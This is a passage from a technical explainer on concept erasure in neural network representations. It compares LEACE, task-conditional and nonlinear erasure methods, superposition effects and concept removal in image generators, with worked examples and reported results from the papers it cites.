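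Suppose an eraser enforces only the overall condition on the states of 100 patients, where each state has two coordinates, W and Z. The covariance of the state with Z is (0.15, 0.25). To guard Z overall, the eraser must map this vector to zero, so the only linear scores available afterwards are multiples of W − 0.6Z, plus a constant.

| Patients | Number | W | W − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, Z = 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
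| W = 1, Z = 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| W = 0, Z = 1 | 10 | 0 | −0.6 |
| W = 0, Z = 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The new score averages 0.2 both for patients with Z = 1 and for those with Z = 0, so it guards the concept overall. But among patients with the same W, the score is 0.6 lower when Z = 1, so anyone who knows W can work out Z exactly from the score. The new score is also worse for the task, because the two largest groups are now 0.4 apart instead of 1, and a little noise would be enough to confuse them.

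Erasing within the task classes can instead remove the information in the second coordinate and keep W, because only that coordinate covaries with Z inside each class. A reader can then predict Z only as well as W itself predicts it. INLP would first remove the Z coordinate and then, because W still predicts Z for 80 of the 100 patients, remove W as well.

Even when W and Z are independent, a state can be guarded overall but not within the classes, because c₀ and c₁ can point in opposite directions and cancel. He and colleagues give an extreme case in which W and Z are independent coin flips and the edited state records only whether they match. The state alone gives no information about Z, but the state and W together determine Z completely.

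Nonlinear erasure does not remove the conflict either. Suppose Z and W are associated, and the edited states are completely independent of Z. He et al. prove that if these states still carry any information about W, they must reveal something about Z to a reader who knows W. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), whose method targets nonlinear readers, reports a trade-off between protection and task performance.

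### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested the conflict on a realistic case. A hospital wants to share the vectors that an image model computes from chest X-rays, without sharing the X-rays. Recipients should be able to detect pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse, but not whether the patient has a chest tube, because that would reveal past treatment. The study used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Pneumothorax is present in about 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, and the difference of 0.77 measures the association.

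They fitted the erasers on some patients and tested them on others, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the attacker who knows the diagnosis, the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis. For each attacker, they used whichever of a logistic regression and a small neural network did better on separate validation data.

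| What is predicted, and by whom | Original | LEACE | Erasure within task classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker who knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, attacker with the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE made the linear reader much worse at detecting pneumothorax, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes. About 73 per cent of the linear reader's decline came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without, as the small example would suggest. Pneumothorax was easier to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one when the reader used the original vectors, but harder after LEACE.

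The within-class eraser is a variant of LEACE that He and colleagues call task-conditional LEACE. It replaces the concept label with two numbers, one for each task class. Each number is Z minus the class's average Z for members of that class, and zero for everyone else. LEACE then removes the covariance with both numbers by deleting at most two directions. Fitting the eraser requires both labels, but the hospital can apply the finished map to new images without knowing either. The variant recovered about three quarters of what the linear reader had lost, and leakage stayed about the same. Results for two other image models were similar, although leakage to the attacker who knew the diagnosis was about 0.02 higher than after ordinary LEACE.

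Common audits would have missed the leakage that remained after LEACE. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. The attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors seemed to add nothing. Tested with the same attacker, the within-class eraser would have looked worse, at 0.857, because it is designed to keep the association between tubes and pneumothorax.

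Most of the remaining leakage comes from nonlinear information, which neither eraser guards against, rather than from the conflict between the two conditions. Logistic regression scored only 0.606 after LEACE, compared with the 0.771 reached using nonlinear information. Part of that 0.606 was due to estimation error on new patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors that were to be released, logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. The within-class eraser lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, so the leakage that the proof predicts for linear readers was present but small.

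A more direct method increased the leakage, raising a neural-network attacker's score on the RAD-DINO vectors from 0.877 to 0.944. The method estimates the average difference between vectors with and without a tube, then subtracts it from every vector with a tube. Part of that difference is due to pneumothorax, so the subtraction makes patients with a tube look healthier than other patients with the same diagnosis. In the small example, it would turn a coordinate containing only W into W − 0.6Z.

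The chest X-rays provide one pair of strongly associated labels, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also used four image models to test 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, stand in for sensitive information. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label still averaged between 0.860 and 0.900.

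Within-class erasure reduced the part of the linear reader's loss that came from comparing people with different concept labels. The average fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, depending on the model. Over all pairs, this reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was concentrated in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where within-class erasure removed about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Within-class erasure therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the association is strong.

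### Preserving the task's covariance

Another remedy is SPLINCE, a method from Holstege and colleagues that keeps the covariance between the states and the task label unchanged. It still guards the concept overall, and it chooses the edit that meets both conditions with the smallest average squared change. A solution exists unless the task and concept directions overlap completely. With two binary labels, that happens only when their covariance vectors are parallel.

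The extra condition is useful when later parts of the network stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" versus "she" as the next word. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the original Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. After LEACE the factor was 7.7, and after SPLINCE it was 13.4. Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes.

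But preserving the covariance does not guarantee that the model will use the information as before. In Llama 2 7B, the same factor rose from 15.7 to 24.3 after SPLINCE, so the edited model relied on factual gender more than the original did. Holstege and colleagues also say that SPLINCE sometimes fails at middle layers because it prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping the edit small. They have no theory of when preserving that covariance should work better than LEACE.

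SPLINCE cannot resolve the conflict that He and colleagues identified. It removes linear information about the concept Z overall and keeps a linear task signal, so when W and Z are associated, it must leave linear information about Z inside at least one task class. In the example with 100 patients, SPLINCE also keeps only W − 0.6Z, but it multiplies this score by about 1.56 so that the class means are again 1 apart. This also increases the difference between patients with the same W but different Z from 0.6 to 0.94.

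SPLINCE also doesn't restore what a newly trained linear reader loses, because it maps the same directions to zero as LEACE. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. The choice of method can matter if training penalises large weights. In biographies where being a professor was correlated with being male, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE as the correlation grew stronger, including in the group on which the classifier did worst.

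### Does information implied by the task belong to the concept?

Before choosing a method, someone has to decide whether the concept includes what the task label implies about it. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that a chest tube is likely. Any representation that reveals the task label unavoidably reveals what the label implies. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this "fundamental leakage" in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*.

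If this information does not count as part of the concept, the aim should be guardedness within each task class. The recipients of the X-ray vectors may learn the diagnosis, so hiding its association with tubes reduces accuracy without preventing an inference they can make anyway. The hospital can still protect the additional information, such as which of two patients with the same diagnosis has a tube. A linear classifier will then still predict tubes better than a constant guess across the whole dataset, so the vectors will fail a standard probe test.

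But implied information can also do harm. Stadler and colleagues found that labels for whether a face is "attractive" revealed something about the person's gender, and people who agreed to share only the attractiveness label might not expect that. Protecting one attribute may also leave others exposed. When they trained image models to hide the attribute that leaked most, another attribute always leaked. They prove that, if task labels are uncertain, a useful representation must reveal more about some attribute than the task label does.

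Counting the implied information as part of the concept leads to overall guardedness. In a system that screens job applications, men and women would then have the same average linear score, even if the training labels favoured men. That may be right if the labels reflect past discrimination, because preserving what they imply about gender would preserve the discrimination. But the scores would predict those labels less accurately, and might differ by gender among applicants with the same label. Within-class guardedness would instead give men and women with the same label the same average score, and allow the overall averages to differ. Anyone who claims that gender has been removed from the states therefore has to specify which condition they mean.

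## What happens when many features share the same dimensions?

Deleting a direction can damage features that are statistically unrelated to the target. A network often represents more features than its states have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Removing one direction also removes part of every feature whose direction is not at right angles to it.

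### More features than dimensions

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a small network. The network received five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, compressed them into two coordinates, and was trained to reconstruct all five. Training penalized errors on some features more than others. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two with the largest penalties, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

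Packing density is the number of features per dimension, and activation density is the share of inputs on which a feature is active. In the pentagon, these are 2.5 and 10 per cent. A low activation density makes a high packing density workable, because overlapping features interfere mainly when they are active together. Two independent features coincide on one token in 10,000 if each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, but on a quarter of tokens if each is active on half.

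When a network packs its features more densely, more of them overlap any given direction, so deleting that direction damages more features. The damage affects more inputs when those features are active more often.

### What a deletion takes from other features

Suppose a state is a sum of features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is a direction of length 1 and each a is that feature's strength. Projection acts on each term separately. Take a feature f at an angle θ to the deleted direction u, so that f·u = cos θ:

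1. The projection subtracts the part of f along u, which leaves f' = f − (cos θ)u.
2. The squared length of f' is 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ.
3. A reader that measures along f used to get 1 from this feature, and now gets f·f' = 1 − cos²θ.

A feature whose cosine with u is 0.1 therefore loses 1 per cent of its squared length, one at 0.3 loses 9 per cent, and one at 0.7 loses 49 per cent. The sign of the cosine makes no difference, so a feature at −0.3 also loses 9 per cent.

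Deleting u also changes how features overlap. For two features f and g, the dot product after the deletion is f·g − (f·u)(g·u). If f and g start at right angles and each has a cosine of 0.6 with u, their dot product becomes −0.36. A readout along f, which g did not affect before, now changes by −0.36 for every unit of g. The deletion can also remove interference, since two features that overlapped only because both had components along u end up at right angles.

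In the pentagon, deleting one feature's direction removes 9.5 per cent of the squared length of each of its two neighbours and 65 per cent of that of each of the two features on the far side. The four remaining features then lie on a single line, two on each side of the origin. The two on the same side were 72 degrees apart but now differ only in length (0.95 and 0.59), so strong activity in the shorter one is indistinguishable from weaker activity in the longer one.

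### Why the average loss misleads

Averaged over all five features, including the target, the pentagon's loss is exactly 50 per cent, which is also the share of dimensions removed. For random features, the average loss also equals the share of dimensions removed. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes always add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, no axis is favoured, so each square averages 1/d, and deleting r directions removes r/d of the squared length on average. Deleting one direction out of 4,096 removes an average of 0.024 per cent of a random feature's squared length, and deleting 360 out of 768 removes 47 per cent.

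On average, then, deleting a single direction from a wide network removes very little from other features, but some can lose far more. With 4,096 dimensions, a random feature typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with u, so a feature with a cosine of 0.3 loses nearly 370 times the average. Features with related meanings are the most likely to be that close to u.

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) suppressed the direction for red in small networks that compress colours into four or five coordinates, then measured the error in every reconstructed colour. In their best four-coordinate network, the error grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red, and this relationship explained 99 per cent of the variation in error. Lime and purple were unharmed. The conditions were favourable because training had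 deliberately placed red along a known direction.

Later layers can turn a small loss in a feature's strength into a total loss. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which the feature's strength exceeds 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At a strength of 1.05, it outputs 0.05. A 9 per cent loss lowers the strength to about 0.96, so the neuron outputs 0.

Many language models also rescale each state to a standard size before a layer processes it, so shrinking one component enlarges all the others. If the deleted direction accounted for half of a state's squared length, the rescaling would make the remaining components 41 per cent larger.

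### Features that are active most of the time

The argument that superposed features rarely interfere assumes that each is rarely active, but some features are active much of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied sparse-autoencoder entries that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Other researchers had suspected that these entries were a by-product of training the autoencoder.

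Sun and colleagues took states from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by the dense entries, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense entries. As a control, they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries, and the autoencoder trained on those states still learned dense entries. The density therefore comes from the language model's own states.

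Some dense entries track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or document. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, or make next words that start with a particular letter more likely. Most of the very dense entries come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a single line. Deleting a direction that overlaps such a line affects a large share of tokens, whatever their topic.

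One pair affects how confident the model's predictions are, even though it lies largely in a part of the state that has little direct influence on which word comes next. Removing it changed the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible words. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, the effect shrank substantially, so much of it had come from the rescaling.

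In the middle layers, some dense pairs appear to mean different things in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's states along such pairs and asked an AI judge which member of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues say these directions may mark whichever topic is current. If so, labels collected from one kind of text could identify a direction that means something else in other texts.

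They explained fewer than half of the dense entries and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The number of dense entries also depends on the autoencoder's settings. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that autoencoders for GPT-2 small developed many dense entries once they could use about 256 entries per token, and especially at 512. At 512, removing a single entry no longer had narrow effects on the model's output.

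### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher labels each one "weekend" or "weekday" and deletes the difference between the class means. That direction points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The coordinate at right angles to it survives, with these values:

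| Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 |

The weekend and weekday averages are now both zero, as linear guardedness requires. But all seven values differ, so the remaining coordinate still identifies every day. If the researcher labels all seven days separately, their means span the plane. Deleting both dimensions then removes the circle, but it also doubles the average amount removed from random features.

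### At right angles by which measure?

These calculations use the ordinary dot product, but other inner products give other angles. In the toy dataset used earlier to compare erasure methods, the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles under the dot product, but their cosine is −0.8 under the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. LEACE's oblique projection is an orthogonal projection under this second inner product.

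Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that the ordinary dot product has no special status for a language model's final states, because stretching or shearing the states changes the angles between them but leaves the model's predictions identical if the output weights are adjusted to compensate. They propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. A low cosine between two features is therefore weak evidence that deleting one will leave the other intact, unless the cosine is calculated with an inner product suited to the computation that uses the state next.

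### Erasing a cat from an image generator

When a concept is erased from an image generator, any damage to related concepts can be seen in the images. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. It is a set of more than 100 concepts that pairs each erased concept with similar ones. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text, and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether each image showed what the prompt asked for. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP recognised before and after the methods erased "cat".

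| Method | How it edits the generator | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no edit | 100 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| UCE | closed-form change to weights | 47 | 69 | 90 | 68 | 100 |
| MACE | trained adapters, merged by a closed-form solution | 7 | 69 | 86 | 45 | 100 |
| ESD | fine-tuning | 14 | 75 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning against prompts designed to bring the concept back | 19 | 74 | 99 | 77 | 100 |
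| Receler | small trained layers added to the generator | 5 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 100 |

The same pattern appears with closed-form edits, which compute the new weights from a formula, and with fine-tuning, which reaches them through many small training steps. All five methods preserved the concepts of houses and hot-air balloons but damaged those of lynxes and panthers. None of the methods is a simple projection of a hidden state, so these results test the general idea that damage increases with overlap, not the exact cosine formula.

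Human judgements of similarity don't reliably predict which related concepts will be damaged. When UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99 to 37 per cent, but recognition of bighorn sheep fell only from 99 to 96. AdvUnlearn left sheep at 95 per cent but cut ibex from 46 to 14. Recognition rates also don't measure damage to image quality. UCE lowered average recognition of the visually similar concepts only from 85.0 to 82.7 per cent, but people shown pairs of images by Amara and colleagues tended to prefer those from the unedited generator.

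*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured how erasing one concept affected others, using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. The researchers generated 500 images of each concept before and after each erasure and counted how many an image classifier recognised. Erasing "English springer" lowered the counts for the other dog breeds but barely changed those for most concepts in the other groups.

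Angles alone don't explain two of their findings. Erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first, although the cosine between two directions is the same both ways. Two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), also suffered from every erasure, including those of Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The unedited generator had produced recognisable images of them only about 60 per cent of the time. Weakly represented concepts may be so close to a threshold that any disturbance pushes them below it.

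Stricter testing also shows damage to mostly unrelated concepts, so the perfect score for houses in EraseBench doesn't show that erasure leaves all such concepts unharmed. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) erased ten mostly unrelated objects one at a time, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier's first guess was right. ESD lowered accuracy on the other nine objects by an average of 19.5 percentage points, and UCE lowered it by 6.7.

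### Protecting the neighbours

For UCE, the overlap calculation can be done exactly. UCE changes a weight matrix W₀ so that the target's prompt vector c produces a neutral output v*, while the outputs for a list of protected concepts change as little as possible. It minimises the total squared error, which allows some error on the protected concepts. With a single target, its formula changes the output for any prompt vector p by

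(v* − W₀c)(cᵀN⁻¹p)

N is the sum of qqᵀ over all the listed vectors q, including the target. Every output moves in the same direction as the target's, and the output for p moves cᵀN⁻¹p / cᵀN⁻¹c times as far. This ratio measures the overlap between p and c with an inner product that gives less weight to directions in which the listed vectors are large. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound, so a protected concept that overlaps the target by this measure must change.

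Their own method, double projection, forces the change to be zero for every protected vector. In the test with ten objects, it left the target recognisable in 0.8 per cent of images and lowered the other objects' scores by 2.4 points. Some loss remained because the generator adds position information to each word's vector and mixes the words, so the vectors it uses differ from the protected ones. If the target is a weighted sum of protected vectors, no edit that meets this constraint can erase it.

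A method called AdaVD comes closer to the projections described earlier. As the generator runs, AdaVD removes the part of each word's internal vector that lies along the target's vector. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that the target's vector also contains structure it shares with its neighbours, such as what all cartoon characters or all faces have in common. Their method, CARE, replaces the target vector t with

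d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The M rows of B are vectors for concepts to keep, and γ is a positive number. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie along the directions in which the kept concepts vary most. When γ is very large, this shrinking has no effect and CARE matches AdaVD.

Upman and colleagues used FID, a distance between two sets of images, to measure how much erasing one concept changed images of others. When they erased the actor Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 13.11 with AdaVD and 5.89 with CARE, and CARE also erased Lee more thoroughly. But CARE did slightly more damage than AdaVD to images of Anne Hathaway when erasing Melania Trump, and it erased Mickey Mouse less thoroughly when removing both him and Snoopy.

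Relatedness only partly predicted the damage here too. When AdaVD erased Snoopy, the FID was 5.72 for Mickey Mouse and 6.07 for a legislator, although FID values for such different subjects are hard to compare.

Strong protection can also bring the target back. At small values of γ, CARE barely erased Bruce Lee. Erasure also weakened when the kept concepts were closely related to him, because protecting them protected part of the target. Amara and colleagues found the same trade-off when they set an eraser to remove cats but retain tigers and panthers. The big cats were better preserved, but cats began to reappear as the researchers added more related concepts to the retained set.

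The choice of replacement gives some control over the damage to other concepts. Most of these methods redirect the target's prompt to an empty or generic one. Bui and colleagues instead redirected it to a close relative, for example by making "English springer" produce a Clumber spaniel, which preserved other concepts better than an empty prompt did. Redirecting to a synonym changed the generator least, but it often failed to erase the target.

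### Suppressing features instead of directions

Projection removes everything along u, including what other features contribute. Suppose a state is u + f, where the target u and another feature f are both active with strength 1 and have a cosine of 0.3. The state's component along u is 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from f, and projection subtracts all of it. If we knew the strengths, we could subtract only u and leave f intact. The remaining component of 0.3 along u would carry no information about the target unless the two features tend to occur together.

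Sparse autoencoders estimate these strengths, so researchers can turn down individual features instead of removing whole directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method PISCES uses related estimates to edit a model's weights. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning features down while the model runs. Full masking sets the entries most active for the target concept to zero. Partial suppression estimates the probability that each activation came from the target concept rather than another labelled concept, then reduces the activation by that fraction. For example, an activation with a 90 per cent probability shrinks to a tenth of its size.

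They applied both methods to Gemma-2-2B's own neurons and to autoencoder entries. The table gives results for an autoencoder with about 65,000 entries, an average of 93 of which were active at a time. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on other concepts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a smaller rise means less general damage.

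| What they suppressed | Selectivity, news topics | Perplexity rise | Selectivity, parts of speech | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, full masking | 0.096 | 16.91 | 0.115 | 22.87 |
| Neurons, partial | 0.347 | 0.39 | 0.224 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder entries, full masking | 0.602 | 4.76 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder entries, partial | 0.601 | 0.23 | 0.302 | 0.34 |

Partial suppression was more selective on autoencoder entries than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Full masking was more selective on autoencoder entries in only 19 of 40, so splitting states into features doesn't help much if the edit either removes a feature completely or leaves it alone. The features also still overlap in what they respond to. In a smaller autoencoder, about 18 per cent of the entries most active for parts of speech were shared by all four categories, compared with about 38 per cent of neurons.

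These scores are better evidence that the damage was limited than that the concept was removed. A selectivity of 0.6 could mean that accuracy on the target fell by 0.6 and nothing else changed, or that it fell by 0.9 while accuracy on other concepts fell by 0.3. Fereidouni and colleagues measured changes in the model's classifications and text predictions, neither of which shows whether a new probe could still find the concept. Partial suppression deliberately keeps much of any activation that could belong to several concepts, so it has no guarantee like linear guardedness. It also needs labelled examples of every concept it is meant to protect.

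### Reserving a direction in advance

Training can also prevent overlap. Fraser and Wielopolski trained their colour networks this way, labelling only about 83 of 96,064 examples as red. They added a penalty of 1 − z·v to each labelled example, where z is the network's internal state, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction for red. A separate penalty on all examples discouraged states from crowding together.

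This was enough to suppress red while the network was running, but not to remove it permanently. When Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights that write to or read from the red coordinate, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, its opposite. Nothing in the training had kept other colours out of that coordinate. Suppression had left cyan unharmed, apparently because it acted only on states that pointed towards red. A full projection would also remove a feature that points the opposite way.

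They then trained networks with five coordinates and added penalties that pushed every example away from the red coordinate. The penalties were strong early in training, to clear the coordinate, and weak later, so that red could occupy it. In the best of these networks, zeroing the weights raised the error for red by 0.34, close to the 0.33 expected if the network output a random colour for each red input. Cyan and the other colours they reported showed no measurable change.

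The results varied considerably between training runs. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each kind and reported the most selective of the best candidates. Among the networks with a reserved coordinate, similarity to red explained an average of 86 per cent of the variation in damage, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They also warn that an input that used to rely on the red coordinate may now produce an unusually short vector before the network rescales it, which could reveal what was removed.

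Reserving directions leaves less space for everything else, though the loss may be modest in a large model. For example, 100 reserved directions would take up 2.4 per cent of a 4,096-dimensional state. The harder problem is keeping the concept inside its reserved space. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, calls language models the most pressing next test. In these models, information about a concept could bypass the reserved directions through connections that skip layers, or later layers could retrieve it from other tokens. Developers would also have to choose the concepts before training, so the method cannot remove a concept they choose only after the model has been trained.

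## Can the concept survive in a form that linear tests miss?

Suppose a network's hidden states form four equally common clusters at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The states with matching signs average (0, 0), and so do the states with opposite signs. The concept is therefore already linearly guarded, and LEACE would leave these states unchanged.

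But the product x₁x₂ is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so a probe that multiplies the coordinates recovers the concept perfectly. A neural network with two hidden neurons can also recover it by computing |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

Something similar happens in real data. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested word vectors after R-LACE had removed gender. A linear classifier predicted gender with 54 per cent accuracy, but one with a curved boundary reached 93 per cent. Nonlinear attackers also did well on the LEACE-erased face embeddings discussed earlier. Avitan and colleagues, however, report that linear methods were enough to erase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

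### What a downstream classifier can leak

Researchers often erase a concept, train a linear classifier on the edited states for another task, and assume that its predictions reveal nothing about the concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved that this assumption holds under certain conditions for a classifier with two classes, but can fail with more.

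A two-way linear classifier draws one boundary and outputs which side a state is on. Anyone who sees only that output can predict the concept only by assigning a concept value to each side. This prediction rule is itself a linear classifier for the concept, so if no such classifier beats guessing, predictions from the output can't either.

The theorem requires a binary concept and covers only classifiers that output one of two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so in effect it needs guardedness by accuracy rather than by convex loss. The four clusters fail this condition. The rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" picks out the cluster at (1, 1), and labeling that cluster "agree" and the others "differ" is correct for three of the four clusters. Whenever a downstream classifier with this boundary answered yes, it would reveal that the signs agree.

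A second result bounds the leak. Suppose both concept values are equally common and linear classifiers beat guessing by at most ε. For each of the downstream classifier's two answers, the bound uses the difference in how often it gives that answer to the groups with each concept value. These two differences add up to at most 4ε. In the example, ε is 0.25. The classifier outputs yes for half the states with matching signs and for none of the others, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the most the bound allows.

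With more than two classes, the classifier computes one linear score per class, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and picks the most probable class. For example, four classes could have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The state (1, 1) then gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first class. Each of the other clusters likewise gets its own class. Every score averages zero for both concept values, so the scores are linearly guarded. But picking the highest score is nonlinear, and the chosen class identifies the cluster and therefore the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell extend this construction to other arrangements of regions with linear boundaries, provided that all states in a region share a concept value.

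They also tested BERT encodings of biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender. But when they trained a classifier specifically so that its labels would carry gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. This shows that a classifier can leak gender after the removal, but one trained for an ordinary task may not leak as much.

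The result matters for language models because their output layer is a softmax classifier with one class per token. The token this layer picks can still depend on a concept erased from the final states. Earlier work had argued that the layer could not recover such a concept because it is linear, but that argument applies only to the scores. If the deletion happens at an earlier layer, the many nonlinear neurons in the remaining layers could also compute something like the size of x₁ + x₂.

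### Erasing in an expanded space

One way to erase a nonlinear concept is to add features until the concept becomes linear, then delete it there. If each state in the example also listed the product x₁x₂, a deletion could remove that entry. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* does this with kernels, which are functions that give the dot product of two expanded feature lists without writing the lists out. The method runs R-LACE's game between a classifier and a projection in the expanded space. It then trains a small neural network to produce ordinary states whose expanded features match the edited ones.

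On word vectors labelled by gender, attackers using the same kernel and settings as the eraser predicted gender with an average accuracy of 49 to 75 per cent, depending on the kernel. Other attackers did much better. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial attacker with different settings scored 98 per cent, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97 per cent whichever kernel the eraser used. Even the lowest same-kernel score, 49 per cent for the sigmoid kernel, is weak evidence of erasure, because sigmoid attackers scored the same after purely linear erasure.

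The deletion left most other information intact. The vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a test on BERT representations of biographies, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* explains that the protection does not transfer because the deletion is still linear inside the expanded space, so it blocks only linear tests there. Another kernel or a neural network can combine the expanded features nonlinearly, just as the product combines x₁ and x₂.

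### Moving states to a probe's boundary

Iskander and colleagues' method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), uses a neural network as the probe. The probe gives each state a score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. IGBP moves each state towards the boundary where the score is zero:

x' = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

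It then trains a new probe on the edited states and repeats the step. If the probe is linear, the formula gives exactly the projection used in INLP.

When the probe's boundary is curved, one step can fall short of it. With the probe f(x) = x₁x₂, the state (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5). The scores shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.25 and −0.25, but the coordinates still have the same sign in the first state and opposite signs in the second, so a new probe can recover the concept perfectly. IGBP's probes are piecewise linear, which makes each step more accurate, but making one probe fail doesn't guarantee that the next will fail.

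On word vectors, IGBP lowered the accuracy of the classifier with a curved boundary to 70 per cent, compared with 94 per cent after INLP and 96 per cent after kernel erasure. On tweets labelled by the author's dialect, which stood in for race, a neural network's accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 75.7 to 56.5 per cent, while accuracy on sentiment fell by only one point. IGBP removed much more nonlinear information than the earlier methods, but classifiers could still partly recover the concept.

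### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which still uses an orthogonal projection but chooses it to make the classes' entire distributions match, not just their means. To measure the mismatch between two classes, LEOPARD adds the average similarity of two states within each class, then subtracts twice the average similarity of two states from different classes. With LEOPARD's Gaussian similarity, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

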